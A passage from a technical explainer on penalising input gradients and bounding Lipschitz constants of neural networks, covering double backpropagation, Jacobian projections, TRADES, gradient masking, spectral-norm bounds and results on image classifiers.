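Suppose an opponent tries to raise the loss by moving four data points, with a movement limit of 0.1. If the limit applies to each point, the opponent moves every point by 0.1, which is adversarial training. If it applies to the mean movement, the opponent moves only the point where the loss is steepest, by 0.4. If it applies to the root mean square movement, the opponent moves each point in proportion to the slope of the loss there. The penalty in this last case is the square root of the Tikhonov penalty on the loss, so both penalties put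 functions in the same order, although equal values of the tuning parameter have different effects.

These formulas become accurate as α shrinks. For p above 1, Gao and colleagues require that the gradient of the loss not change abruptly, a condition that ReLU networks violate at their kinks. For p = 1, the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) shows that for convex losses the worst mean loss exactly equals the ordinary mean loss plus α times the Lipschitz constant of the loss. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) explains that such results require the loss to reach its steepest slope infinitely far away. The opponent can then move a tiny share of the data very far without exceeding the limit on the mean distance.

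### From the steepest slope to the average, and back

A Lipschitz bound limits the Tikhonov penalty. If no slope exceeds L, the average squared slope is at most L², whatever the distribution of the data. With several outputs, the penalty is the average squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, which is the sum of the Jacobian's squared singular values. Each squared singular value is at most L², and at most k of them are nonzero, where k is the smaller of the numbers of inputs and outputs, so the penalty is at most kL². For example, a classifier with ten outputs and a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a penalty of at most 10.

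The converse fails. Consider the function

f(x) = max(0, 1 − |x|/δ),

a cone of height 1 over a ball of radius δ around the origin. Let the data be spread evenly over the ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. The slope is 1/δ under the cone and zero everywhere else. The cone covers a share δᵈ of the volume, so the mean squared slope is δᵈ × 1/δ², or δᵈ⁻². For δ = 0.1, the values are as follows.

| Number of inputs d | Share of inputs under the cone | Mean slope | Mean squared slope | Steepest slope |
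|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 10 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸ | 10 |

With ten inputs, the cone adds very little to a penalty on the mean squared slope. Narrowing the cone to δ = 0.01 makes it ten times steeper, with a slope of 100, but reduces the mean squared slope to 10⁻¹⁶.

The same construction can fit any labels. Take 1,000 training inputs in ten dimensions, at least 0.2 apart and at least 0.1 from the edge of the ball, and give each a random label of 1 or −1. Placing a cone or an inverted cone on each input fits every label exactly. The mean squared slope is 1,000 × 10⁻⁸, or 10⁻⁵. The function is zero on all but one ten-millionth of the volume, so it memorises the training data without predicting anything about new inputs.

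Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, remark that a function made of narrow cones can interpolate data with a mean squared gradient that is exponentially small in the input dimension. Their theorem relating model size to smoothness therefore concerns the Lipschitz constant. They also explain why the Poincaré inequality doesn't rule out such a function. The inequality guarantees that the mean squared gradient is at least some multiple of the function's variance, but this function is zero nearly everywhere, so its variance is tiny too.

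### Why dimension matters

In one dimension, a small mean squared slope does rule out tall, narrow spikes. The cone in the table has a penalty of 10 for d = 1, which would rise to 100 if δ fell to 0.01. Small, steep changes are still possible. A cone of height 0.001 and radius 0.0001 has a slope of 10 but a mean squared slope of only 0.01.

With three or more inputs, the penalty on a full-height spike falls as the spike narrows, because the volume it occupies shrinks faster than its squared slope grows. With two inputs, these effects cancel and the cone's penalty stays at 1 for every δ, but another shape can have a smaller penalty. This function equals 1 within a radius r of the origin, then falls linearly with the logarithm of distance, reaching zero at radius 1. Its mean squared slope is 2/ln(1/r), which is 0.29 for r = 10⁻³, 0.14 for r = 10⁻⁶, and approaches zero as r shrinks.

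Penalising a higher power of the slope changes the threshold. The mean p-th power of the cone's slope is δᵈ⁻ᵖ, so narrowing the cone reduces the penalty when p is smaller than d and increases it when p is larger. El Alaoui, Cheng and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic behavior of ℓ_p-based Laplacian regularization in semi-supervised learning*, found the same threshold in a problem where only a few data points have labels. The method fits these labels exactly and penalises differences in the function between neighbouring points. As the number of unlabelled points grows, the fitted function becomes spiky if p is at most d and stays smooth if p is at least d + 1. *Analysis of p-Laplacian Regularization in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2017) credits Nadler, Srebro and Zhou with first observing that the squared penalty becomes uninformative in two or more dimensions. The solution is then nearly constant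 away from the labelled points. According to *Rates of Convergence for Laplacian Semi-Supervised Learning with Low Labeling Rates* (2020), this happens whenever the number of labels stays fixed while the number of unlabelled points grows without limit.

Images have far fewer effective dimensions than pixels, but still more than two. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates of slightly over 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. By this reasoning, a squared-gradient penalty alone cannot prevent spikes on either data set, though the architecture and the training algorithm may still prevent them.

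Penalising the maximum slope ignores where the data lie. El Alaoui and colleagues illustrate this in one dimension with two overlapping clusters centred at 0 and 4, each following a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The point at 0 is labelled −1 and the point at 4 is labelled 1. With unlimited unlabelled data, minimising the largest slope gives a straight line between the two labelled points. Their squared penalty weights the slope at each place by the squared density of the data, so the best function is about 14 times steeper midway between the clusters than at their centres. If points in one cluster tend to share a label, the function given by the squared penalty is the better guess. They construct a one-dimensional problem in which the squared penalty has the lower error for this reason.

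### Between the training points

Training algorithms can't average the slope over all possible inputs, so they average it over the training examples, which weakens the penalty further. If the top of each cone is cut off, the function can be constant within 0.05 of every training input and then fall to zero by 0.1. The slope is then zero at all 1,000 training inputs, but 20 at distances between 0.05 and 0.1 from each one. A penalty evaluated at the training inputs is therefore zero, whether it uses the mean, the mean square or the maximum.

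*Nonsmooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization* (2022) describes the largest slope over the training points as an empirical alternative to the Lipschitz constant, but Finlay and colleagues warn that it can grossly underestimate the true value. Gao and colleagues prove that it approaches the Lipschitz constant as the number of random samples grows, though convergence can be extremely slow. A random input lands under the ten-dimensional cone with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, so a million samples have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of detecting it. The proof also applies to a fixed function, whereas in training the function is chosen after the samples and can end up flat at those points.

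In a milder case from real networks, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the average size of the loss gradient fell on the training images during training but rose on test images. This gap widened with the number of inputs. For trained networks, *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) therefore treats the largest Jacobian norm on the training set only as a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant.

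### Linear models

A linear model with one output, f(x) = θ · x, has slope ‖θ‖ everywhere, including between the training points, so its mean slope, root mean square slope and Lipschitz constant are equal. With the ridge coefficients 0.973 and 0.978 from the earlier example, all three are 1.38, and the squared slope is 1.90.

Gao and colleagues prove an exact result for linear classifiers that doesn't require a small α. If an opponent can move the inputs by a mean distance of up to α but can't change the labels, the largest possible mean logistic loss (the cross-entropy of a linear score) is the ordinary mean loss plus α‖θ‖. With several outputs, the Frobenius and spectral norms still differ.

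### From weight decay to a Lipschitz bound

The weight decay penalty does not depend on the input, yet it limits the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. In a network with k layers whose activation functions, like ReLU, have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, each layer can stretch a change in its input by at most the spectral norm of its weight matrix. Luo uses the rule for composed functions to show that the network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of these norms.

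The inequality between arithmetic and geometric means connects this product to the sum that weight decay penalises. It states that the k-th root of the product of k non-negative numbers never exceeds their average. Apply it to the squared spectral norms, and then replace each of them with the squared Frobenius norm, which is at least as large. If S is the sum of all the squared weights, then

L ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖Wₖ‖ ≤ (S/k)^(k/2).

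For the earlier chain of ten layers that each multiply by 2, S = 40 and the formula gives 4⁵ = 1,024, the exact slope. For the chain that multiplies by 10 and then by 0.1, the formula gives about 50, although the slope is 1. The bound is much looser for wide layers. A layer that rotates a vector of 1,000 numbers has a spectral norm of 1, but its squared weights sum to 1,000. Ten such layers have a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the formula gives a bound of 10¹⁵. *Statistical Guarantees for Regularized Neural Networks* (2020) uses the same inequality without the squares to show that if L layer norms sum to at most 2, their product is at most (2/L)ᴸ, which is about 10⁻⁷ for ten layers.

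A network with small weights therefore has a small Lipschitz constant, but a network with large weights can also have a small one. *Function Norms and Regularization in Deep Networks* (2017) gives the extreme case, where setting a single layer to zero makes the output zero for every input, however large the other weights are.

Training with weight decay narrows this gap because it favours the weights with the smallest sum of squares for a given function, such as 1 and 1 instead of 10 and 0.1. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) shows that weight decay quickly balances adjacent layers in deep linear networks. In a balanced network with k layers, the sum of squared weights depends only on the product of the matrices, and equals k times the sum of the product's singular values, each raised to the power 2/k. *PathProx* (2022) finds that for individual ReLU units, weight decay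 ends up penalising the length of a unit's incoming weight vector multiplied by the length of its outgoing weight vector. This product bounds the unit's Lipschitz constant, so weight decay keeps these constants small on average rather than limiting the largest.

The power 2/k makes weight decay a weak control on the slope of a deep network. In a ten-layer chain, the squared weights must sum to at least 10 for a slope of 1 and at least 40 for a slope of 1,024. This minimum penalty rises by a factor of 4, while a penalty on the squared slope would rise by a factor of about a million.

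### A penalty or a constraint

A penalty's tuning parameter sets the trade-off between training error and smoothness, but the smoothness of the result also depends on the data. For the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), ridge regression with λ = 1 gives a slope of 1.67. If the data contain 100 copies of each point, the same λ gives 1.996, because the copies multiply the summed error by 100 and leave the penalty unchanged. A constraint that the slope must not exceed 1.67 gives 1.67 in both cases, but the training error is not known in advance and may be unacceptably high.

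Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, develop two training methods that use the same Lipschitz bound, which is tighter than the product of spectral norms. One adds μL² to the loss, where L is the bound and μ the tuning parameter. The other fixes L in advance. Their algorithm keeps two copies of the weights, adjusts one to lower the loss and the other to satisfy the bound, and pulls the copies together. They prove that the second copy obeys the chosen bound throughout training. They also note that the fit generally gets worse as the chosen bound gets smaller.

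A penalty on layer norms may fail to reduce their product. Couellan (2019), in *The coupling effect of Lipschitz regularization in deep neural networks*, trained networks to predict Boston house prices and reported the product of three layer norms for each. The product was 10.0 without a penalty, but 12.3 with a penalty on the product and 13.5 with a separate penalty on each layer. The penalty on the product still gave the lowest error on held-out data at every level of input noise, although one small data set is weak evidence for a general advantage.

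Couellan argues that limiting each layer's norm separately is stricter than limiting the product of the norms. In a chain of two layers, the weights 10 and 0.1 satisfy a limit of 1 on the product but violate a limit of 1 on each layer. In a ReLU network, however, the stricter limit excludes no functions. Dividing one layer's weights and intercepts by 10 and multiplying the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged, so any network whose product is at most 1 has an equivalent in which every layer norm is at most 1. Any difference in results must therefore come from how training proceeds or from the exact form of the penalty.

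A proven Lipschitz bound applies to every input, including inputs unlike any in the training data, whether a constraint or a penalty produced it. A small mean squared slope only limits the share of the data that can have steep slopes. If the mean over the whole population is 0.01, at most 1% of inputs can have a slope of 1 or more, because a larger share would push the mean above 0.01. This may be enough when disturbances are accidental and inputs arrive at random, but an attacker can search for those steep inputs.

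## How is output change penalised during training?

To penalise output change, the training algorithm must measure how strongly the network responds to changes in each example, then compute how to adjust the weights to reduce that response. Methods differ in how much computation they need and in which quantity they differentiate.

### Logits, probabilities and loss

A penalty can apply to the derivatives of a classifier's logits, its probabilities or its loss, and these derivatives can shrink for different reasons. The logits are the classifier's raw scores, one for each class. The network turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability.

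The chain rule gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the input as

∇ℓ = Jᵀ(p − t),

where J is the Jacobian of the logits, p is the list of probabilities, and t is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. This product can be small because J is small, which means that the network is smooth. It can also be small because p is close to t, which only means that the network is confident and correct.

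Suppose a yes-or-no classifier has a score of 2 at some input, with a slope of 1. The probability of the correct class is 0.88, and the slope of the loss is 0.12. Multiplying the score by 5 everywhere raises its slope to 5 but lowers the slope of the loss to 0.0002. The decision boundary, where the score is zero, stays in place, so an attacker needs the same perturbation as before. Overconfidence has reduced the loss-gradient penalty without making the classifier more robust. Scaling up the score doesn't reduce the penalty on misclassified examples, where p − t stays large and a steeper score makes the loss steeper too, but a large network may misclassify few of its training examples.

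The derivatives of the probabilities shrink as the network becomes more confident, so a penalty on them can fall without the decision boundary moving. The derivatives of the logits do not shrink in this way, and *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) reports somewhat better accuracy from penalising logits than from penalising probabilities, in a test with 2,000 training digits from MNIST. However, a logit penalty can fall when the network becomes less confident. Halving every logit cuts the squared derivatives to a quarter and also leaves the boundary where it was. The training loss counteracts this because it rises when correct answers become less confident.

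### Double backpropagation

Backpropagation is the standard algorithm for computing a network's derivatives. A forward pass computes the output layer by layer, and a backward pass then applies the chain rule from the output back to the weights. Continuing the backward pass to the input also gives the input gradient. In 1991 and 1992, Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun added the square of this gradient to the loss to improve accuracy on new data, a method called double backpropagation. In *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019), Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida describe it as the earliest attempt they know of to penalise large input derivatives.

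The penalty depends on the weights, so training has to differentiate it as well. The smallest useful example is a network with one input x, one hidden unit with activation function φ, and one output y. For simplicity, the penalty here applies to the slope of the output.

| Stage | What the algorithm computes |
|---|---|
| Forward pass | a = wx + b, then h = φ(a), then y = vh |
| First backward pass | ∂y/∂h = v, then ∂y/∂a = vφ′(a), then ∂y/∂x = wvφ′(a), or g for short |
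| Penalty | R = ½g² |
| Second backward pass | ∂R/∂v = gwφ′(a) |
| | ∂R/∂w = gvφ′(a) + gwvφ″(a)x |
| | ∂R/∂b = gwvφ″(a) |

The second backward pass runs back through the first backward pass and then through the forward pass, so *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019) treats it as ordinary backpropagation in a network of twice the depth. The φ″ terms arise because changing w or b changes a, and with it the slope of the activation function. If φ is the sigmoid, x = w = 1, b = 0 and v = 4, the φ″ term reduces ∂R/∂w from 0.62 to 0.33.

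For ReLU, φ″ is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it doesn't exist, so these terms vanish. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) derives the same result for deeper ReLU networks, where a penalty on the slope of the output sends no gradient to the intercepts. The intercepts help determine where the kinks lie, so the penalty can flatten a steep piece of the function but gives no direct signal for moving a kink away from the data. A loss-gradient penalty does send some signal to the intercepts through p − t, but overconfidence can shrink this factor.

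Most deep learning software now performs the second pass automatically. Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass per batch. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) count five passes in total with a loss-gradient penalty. On eight graphics processors, a batch took 1.85 seconds with the penalty and 0.75 seconds without it. *Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks* (2026) also objects to the method's memory use and numerical overflow, and proposes carrying derivatives forward through the layers instead.

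### Random projections of the Jacobian

One backward pass gives the derivatives of a single number. The full Jacobian of a classifier with C classes therefore takes C backward passes, which means 1,000 for ImageNet. Hoffman and colleagues avoid most of this cost with the identity

‖J‖² = C × average of ‖vᵀJ‖²,

where the bars on the left stand for the Frobenius norm and v is a random vector of length 1 with one entry per class. The vector vᵀJ is the gradient of v · z, where z is the list of logits. Since v · z is a single number, one backward pass is enough.

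The identity holds because v is equally likely to point in any direction. Its squared entries sum to 1, so each averages 1/C, and the products of different entries average to zero. The average of ‖vᵀJ‖² is therefore the sum of the squared entries of J, divided by C. For the earlier matrix A with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), the squared Frobenius norm is 50. The vector v = (1, 0) gives an estimate of 2 × 9 = 18, and v = (0, 1) gives 2 × 41 = 82. Single estimates range from 10 to 90, but they average exactly 50. One of the formulas Hoffman and colleagues print for the estimate omits the factor C, but their algorithm includes it.

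They also prove that the variance of a single estimate, divided by the square of its mean, is at most 2(C − 1)/(C + 2), where C is the number of classes. This is below 2 for any network and any C. In a batch of 100 images with similar Jacobians, the errors partly cancel, and the typical error of the average is at most about 14%. In their test on MNIST, one projection per image gave practically the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as the exact penalty. Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual on MNIST and about twice as long for a larger network on CIFAR-10.

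The method is still in use. *ROAD* (2026) applies it to a network that helps to train an image generator. The paper warns that each projected gradient must be squared before averaging, because otherwise the random signs of v would cancel and the estimate would approach zero.

### Finite differences

A cheaper way to measure slope is to compare the loss at two nearby points. The algorithm computes the input gradient, rescales it to a vector d of length 1, and from then on treats d as fixed. It then penalises

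(ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)) / h,

or the square of this, where h is a small step. As h shrinks, the ratio approaches the length of the gradient. Adjusting the weights takes only ordinary backpropagation at the two points. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, chose finite differences because in their view double backpropagation does not scale, and trained ImageNet models in 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards.

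The step size h must be small enough to estimate the slope accurately but large enough to avoid rounding error. For the loss x² at x = 1, the slope is 2, but a step of 0.1 gives an estimate of 2.1 and a step of 1 gives 3. In half-precision arithmetic, numbers just above 1 are about 0.001 apart, so with h = 0.0001 the two losses would round to the same value and the slope would appear to be zero. A larger step also helps with ReLU networks, because if a kink lies between x and x + hd, the difference depends on the kink's exact position, so the intercepts receive a training signal.

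### Consistency penalties

A consistency penalty compares the network's output on a clean input with its output on a perturbed copy. The simplest version adds Gaussian noise ξ of variance η² and penalises the average of ‖f(x + ξ) − f(x)‖². For small noise, this is η² times the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian. Ordinary training with noise compares the noisy output with the target, but this penalty compares it with the clean output, so Bishop's product of residual and curvature does not appear. For the earlier model y = ax², the penalty is η² × 4a²x² + 3a²η⁴, where 4a²x² is the squared slope. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) tests penalties with both random and adversarial perturbations.

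Virtual adversarial training looks for the perturbation of a given length that changes the predicted probabilities most. It usually measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. The divergence is at its minimum at the clean input, so its gradient there is zero and cannot be used to identify the worst direction. The method uses second derivatives instead. For a small perturbation r, the divergence is approximately ½rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, and the worst direction is the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue.

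Power iteration finds this direction, as *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019) explains. The algorithm starts with a random vector, multiplies it by H, rescales it, and repeats. If change is measured by the squared length of the output change and the Jacobian is the matrix A, then H is AᵀA up to a constant factor. AᵀA has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25), so the worst direction is (1, 1). Starting from (1, 0), which is 45 degrees off, one multiplication gives (25, 20), which is 6 degrees off, and a second brings the error below 1 degree. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, therefore need no more than two pairs of forward and backward passes to approximate the penalty's gradient. Because the penalty uses no labels, it also works on unlabelled images.

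Overconfidence can reduce this penalty too. For a yes-or-no classifier, the divergence is approximately ½p(1 − p) times the squared change in the score, so the same change is penalised less as the predicted probability p approaches 0 or 1. The weight p(1 − p) also appears in Bishop's calculation for cross-entropy.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduced TRADES, which minimises the ordinary loss on clean inputs plus a multiple of the largest KL divergence between the network's outputs on a clean input and on any permitted perturbation of it. The method is motivated by splitting the error under attack into natural error, from clean inputs that the network gets wrong, and boundary error, from inputs that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attack to succeed. Minimising the loss on clean inputs reduces natural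 error, while minimising the divergence reduces boundary error by pushing the boundary away from the data.

TRADES finds the perturbation by taking several projected gradient steps. Each step moves the input in the direction that increases the divergence, then brings it back inside the permitted range if it has left. The search has to start from a randomly shifted input because the divergence's gradient is zero at the clean input. Each step requires another forward and backward pass.

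A network incurs no consistency penalty if it gives the same wrong answer for an input and all its perturbed copies, or if its output never changes, so accuracy depends entirely on the ordinary loss. A weak search for perturbations also makes the penalty too small, because it misses the ones that change the output most. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) examines overestimated robustness in TRADES.

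### Small gradients without robustness

A penalty can miss steep places between the points where it measures the slope, as with the flat-topped cones in the previous section. An attack that follows the gradient fails on the flat tops because it has no direction to follow. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) uses the term gradient masking for defences that leave an attacker without useful gradients. Its listed causes include operations without derivatives, numerical instability, randomness in the network, and gradients that vanish or explode.

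Gradient masking can make a network look more robust than it is, even when the network was trained without any defence. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attacked a normally trained ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on 10,000 ImageNet images. It withstood a ten-step gradient attack on 0.25% of them. On those images the sum of the absolute entries of the loss gradient averaged 0.03, compared with 3,021 where the attack succeeded. A stronger set of attacks reduced the accuracy to zero, so the ten-step attack had probably failed because the gradients were too small to use.

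A test by Hoffman and colleagues suggests that overconfidence can make a network seem robust. They trained a network by defensive distillation, which divides the logits by a temperature before converting them to probabilities. The network seemed robust when the temperature was 100 in training and 1 during the attack. When the attack also used a temperature of 100, which made the probabilities less extreme, the network was fragile.

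Sampling gradients at more points does not necessarily help, because a staircase function with tiny steps has zero slope almost everywhere and still rises. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) uses such a function to show that CLEVER, a gradient-based robustness score, can overestimate the perturbation needed to fool a network.

Comparing several attacks is more informative. According to *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021), many-step attacks should normally do better than one-step attacks, and attacks that use the network's gradients should do better than attacks that don't. The opposite result suggests masking. A large gap between one-step and many-step attacks is another warning sign. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network on one-step attacks alone, and by its 57th pass through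 the training data it had 52% accuracy against one-step attacks but 9.78% against 100-step attacks.

AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, automates part of this comparison. As *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes, it has four main components:

- a projected gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss;
- a projected gradient attack on a ratio of differences between logits;
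- an attack called FAB, which looks for a nearby decision boundary;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all.

The ratio in the second attack stays the same if all the logits grow by the same factor, so overconfidence does not weaken the attack. AutoAttack is a strong test, but a model that passes it may still have adversarial examples.

### Results on image classifiers

The early evidence came from easier tests. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, found that networks trained with an input-gradient penalty resisted adversarial examples made for other networks. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a later survey, reports that Ross and Doshi-Velez got very good results against a one-step attack and one other attack by combining the penalty with adversarial training,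 but that each method almost doubled the computation needed for training. Examples made for another network are a weak test. In the 2024 study, a network trained with the penalty had 63.59% accuracy against such examples, 54% when the attacker used the network's own gradients, and 51.58% under AutoAttack.

Hoffman and colleagues reduced the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian from 32.9 to 1.1 on MNIST with no loss of accuracy, and from 115 to 4 on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell from 76.8% to 75.4%. On MNIST, their penalty withstood two many-step attacks better than adversarial training did, but the comparison favoured the penalty because the adversarial training used one-step attacks that changed each pixel by at most 1% of its range, while one of the tests allowed about 12.5%. In preliminary ImageNet results, from a single run at each penalty strength, the penalty improved resistance to attacks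 but did not visibly improve resistance to random noise.

Finlay and Oberman claimed in 2019 that gradient penalties were competitive with adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues dispute that any earlier work had shown this on ImageNet. They tested the idea on a Swin Transformer, an image model with smooth activation functions, starting from a network that others had already trained. Their training loss was

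0.8 × ℓ + 1.2 × ε × (sum of the absolute entries of ∇ℓ),

where ε is the size of the attack, 4/255 of a pixel's range, converted to the scale of the network's input. This is the first-order form of adversarial training against attacks limited by their largest entry. The comparison was a leading adversarial training method that used three attack steps at each update. AutoAttack gave the following accuracies.

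| Training | Clean images | Attack of 1/255 | Attack of 2/255 | Attack of 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

Training with the penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training and took 63% of the time per batch, without using any perturbed images. Overconfidence is unlikely to explain the result, since AutoAttack includes an attack on ratios of logits and one that needs no gradients. Doubling the number of steps in most of the attacks changed the success rate by 0.02 percentage points. A stronger penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.48%, but clean accuracy fell to about 76%.

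Smooth activation functions were essential at this penalty strength. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a trained ResNet-50 and replaced its ReLUs with GeLU or SiLU, two smooth functions of similar shape. They briefly retrained all the versions, then trained each for 50 epochs with either robust training method.

| Activation function | Gradient penalty: clean, attacked | Adversarial training: clean, attacked |
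|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94%, 6.82% | 59.46%, 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34%, 30.00% | 59.34%, 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84%, 30.58% | 60.58%, 33.40% |

Changing from ReLU to GeLU raised robust accuracy by 23 percentage points with the penalty, but by only 1 point with adversarial training. This fits the calculation for double backpropagation, in which every term containing φ″ vanishes for ReLU. The penalty can still work with ReLU at lower strengths, as Hoffman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network shows. Even smooth networks collapsed if the learning rate was too high at the start or did not adapt during training, which may explain some of the earlier failures.

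The remaining gap to adversarial training seems to come from how the network behaves between training images. The loss gradients of the two Swin networks had the same average length on clean images, 0.31, but the gradient and the curvature grew faster along an attack's path in the penalty-trained network. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that this network may have overfitted to the clean images. The gap to adversarial training stayed below 10 percentage points for attacks of up to 32/255.

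Newer comparisons give mixed results. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) reports comparable robustness from adversarial training and from a penalty on the mean unsquared slope. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) tests a penalty that requires no input derivatives. On MNIST, this penalty matched adversarial training with 40 attack steps when the limit was on the perturbation's Euclidean length. When each pixel could change by at most 0.15 of the pixel range, the penalty fell 35 percentage points behind multi-step adversarial training.

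## How is a network's Lipschitz constant bounded and held down?

A Lipschitz bound has to hold for every input, so it is usually calculated from the network's weights. A penalty on the slope can't establish such a bound because it measures the slope only at or near the training examples.

### The product of spectral norms

Suppose the first layer of a network stretches any change in its input by at most k₁, and the second layer by at most k₂. Then for any inputs u and v,

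‖f₂(f₁(u)) − f₂(f₁(v))‖ ≤ k₂ ‖f₁(u) − f₁(v)‖ ≤ k₂k₁ ‖u − v‖.

For a linear layer this factor is the spectral norm ‖W‖ of its weight matrix, and ReLU never lengthens a change. Repeating the argument for k layers gives the bound that connected weight decay to the Lipschitz constant:

L ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖Wₖ‖.

Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, extend the derivation to other norms. If the size of a change is its largest absolute entry, a layer's constant is the largest row sum of absolute weights. If the size is the sum of absolute entries, the constant is the largest column sum. They also derive the constant for batch normalisation, a layer that divides each signal by its standard deviation and multiplies it by a learned number γ. This constant is the largest ratio of |γ| to standard deviation, so a signal that hardly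 varies can make the bound very large.

The spectral norm takes more computation than a row sum. The usual method is power iteration, which virtual adversarial training also uses to find its worst direction. Here each round multiplies a unit vector v by W and then by Wᵀ, and rescales the result to length 1. The current estimate of the norm is ‖Wv‖. For the earlier matrix A with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) and a starting vector of (1, 0), the estimate is 5 at the start, 6.672 after one round and 6.7077 after two, compared with a true value of 6.7082.

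A convolutional layer, which slides small filters across an image, is also linear, but its matrix is usually too big to write out. If the input and output each have 64 channels of 32 by 32 pixels, the matrix has 4.3 billion entries. Gouk and colleagues avoid constructing it by replacing multiplication by W with a forward pass through the layer, and multiplication by Wᵀ with a backward pass.

Power iteration never overestimates the norm of W, because W stretches no vector by a factor greater than that norm. Stopping early can therefore give a value that is too low, so a product of such values is an estimate rather than a proven bound. Gouk and colleagues ran only a few rounds per training step because of the computation required.

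### How loose the product is

A network might have two layers with the weight matrices diag(2, 1) and diag(1, 2), each followed by a ReLU. Both matrices have a spectral norm of 2, so multiplying the norms gives a bound of 4 for the pair. But the first layer doubles only the first coordinate and the second layer doubles only the second, so the pair's true Lipschitz constant is 2. Ten such pairs in a row have a true constant of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and a bound of 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576.

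The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants equals the network's constant only if each activation function carries the direction that one layer stretches most into the direction that the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, calculated that in wide layers whose strongest directions are random and much stronger than all the others, even the most favourable pattern of active units passes on only 1/π of the stretch from one layer to the next. For five linear layers with four activations between them, the product therefore overestimates the network's constant by a factor of about π⁴, or 97.

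They also measured the gap in trained ReLU networks with 20 neurons per layer and only two inputs, few enough for a search over a fine grid to come close to the true constant. Their method, SeqLip, bounds neighbouring layers in pairs, which accounts for some of the misalignment.

| Layers | Data set | Grid search | SeqLip bound | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.36 | 6.56 | 21.5 | 33.0 |
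| 5 | 6.77 | 7.1 | 72.9 | 134 |
| 7 | 5.4 | 6.51 | 130 | 295 |
| 10 | 10.04 | 17.1 | 2,463 | 19,248 |

The product bound is about 5 times too large for four layers and over 1,100 times too large for ten. For AlexNet, an early success of deep learning on photographs, the product bound was 36 million and SeqLip's approximate bound was 5.45 million. AlexNet has too many inputs for a grid search, so Scaman and Virmaux left open how far these values are from the true Lipschitz constant.

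The column for the data set presumably gives the steepest slope at the 15,000 data points, although the paper does not define it. The maximum over a sample cannot exceed the Lipschitz constant, and here it was lower every time, even with so many points in two dimensions. Using gradient ascent to find inputs with steeper slopes does not help with ReLU networks, because their slope is constant within each linear region and its gradient there is therefore zero.

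### Why exact computation is hard

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks. No algorithm can do it for every such network in time polynomial in the network's size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Finding the exact Lipschitz constant is hard even for a network that just adds up the outputs of its hidden units. At any input, the gradient is the sum of the weight vectors of the active units. If no weight vector is a linear combination of the others, then for every subset of units, some input activates exactly the units in that subset. Finding the Lipschitz constant then means finding the subset of vectors with the longest sum, and 50 hidden units have about 10¹⁵ subsets. Exact computation can still be manageable for small networks, and its difficulty does not rule out good upper bounds.

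### Semidefinite programming

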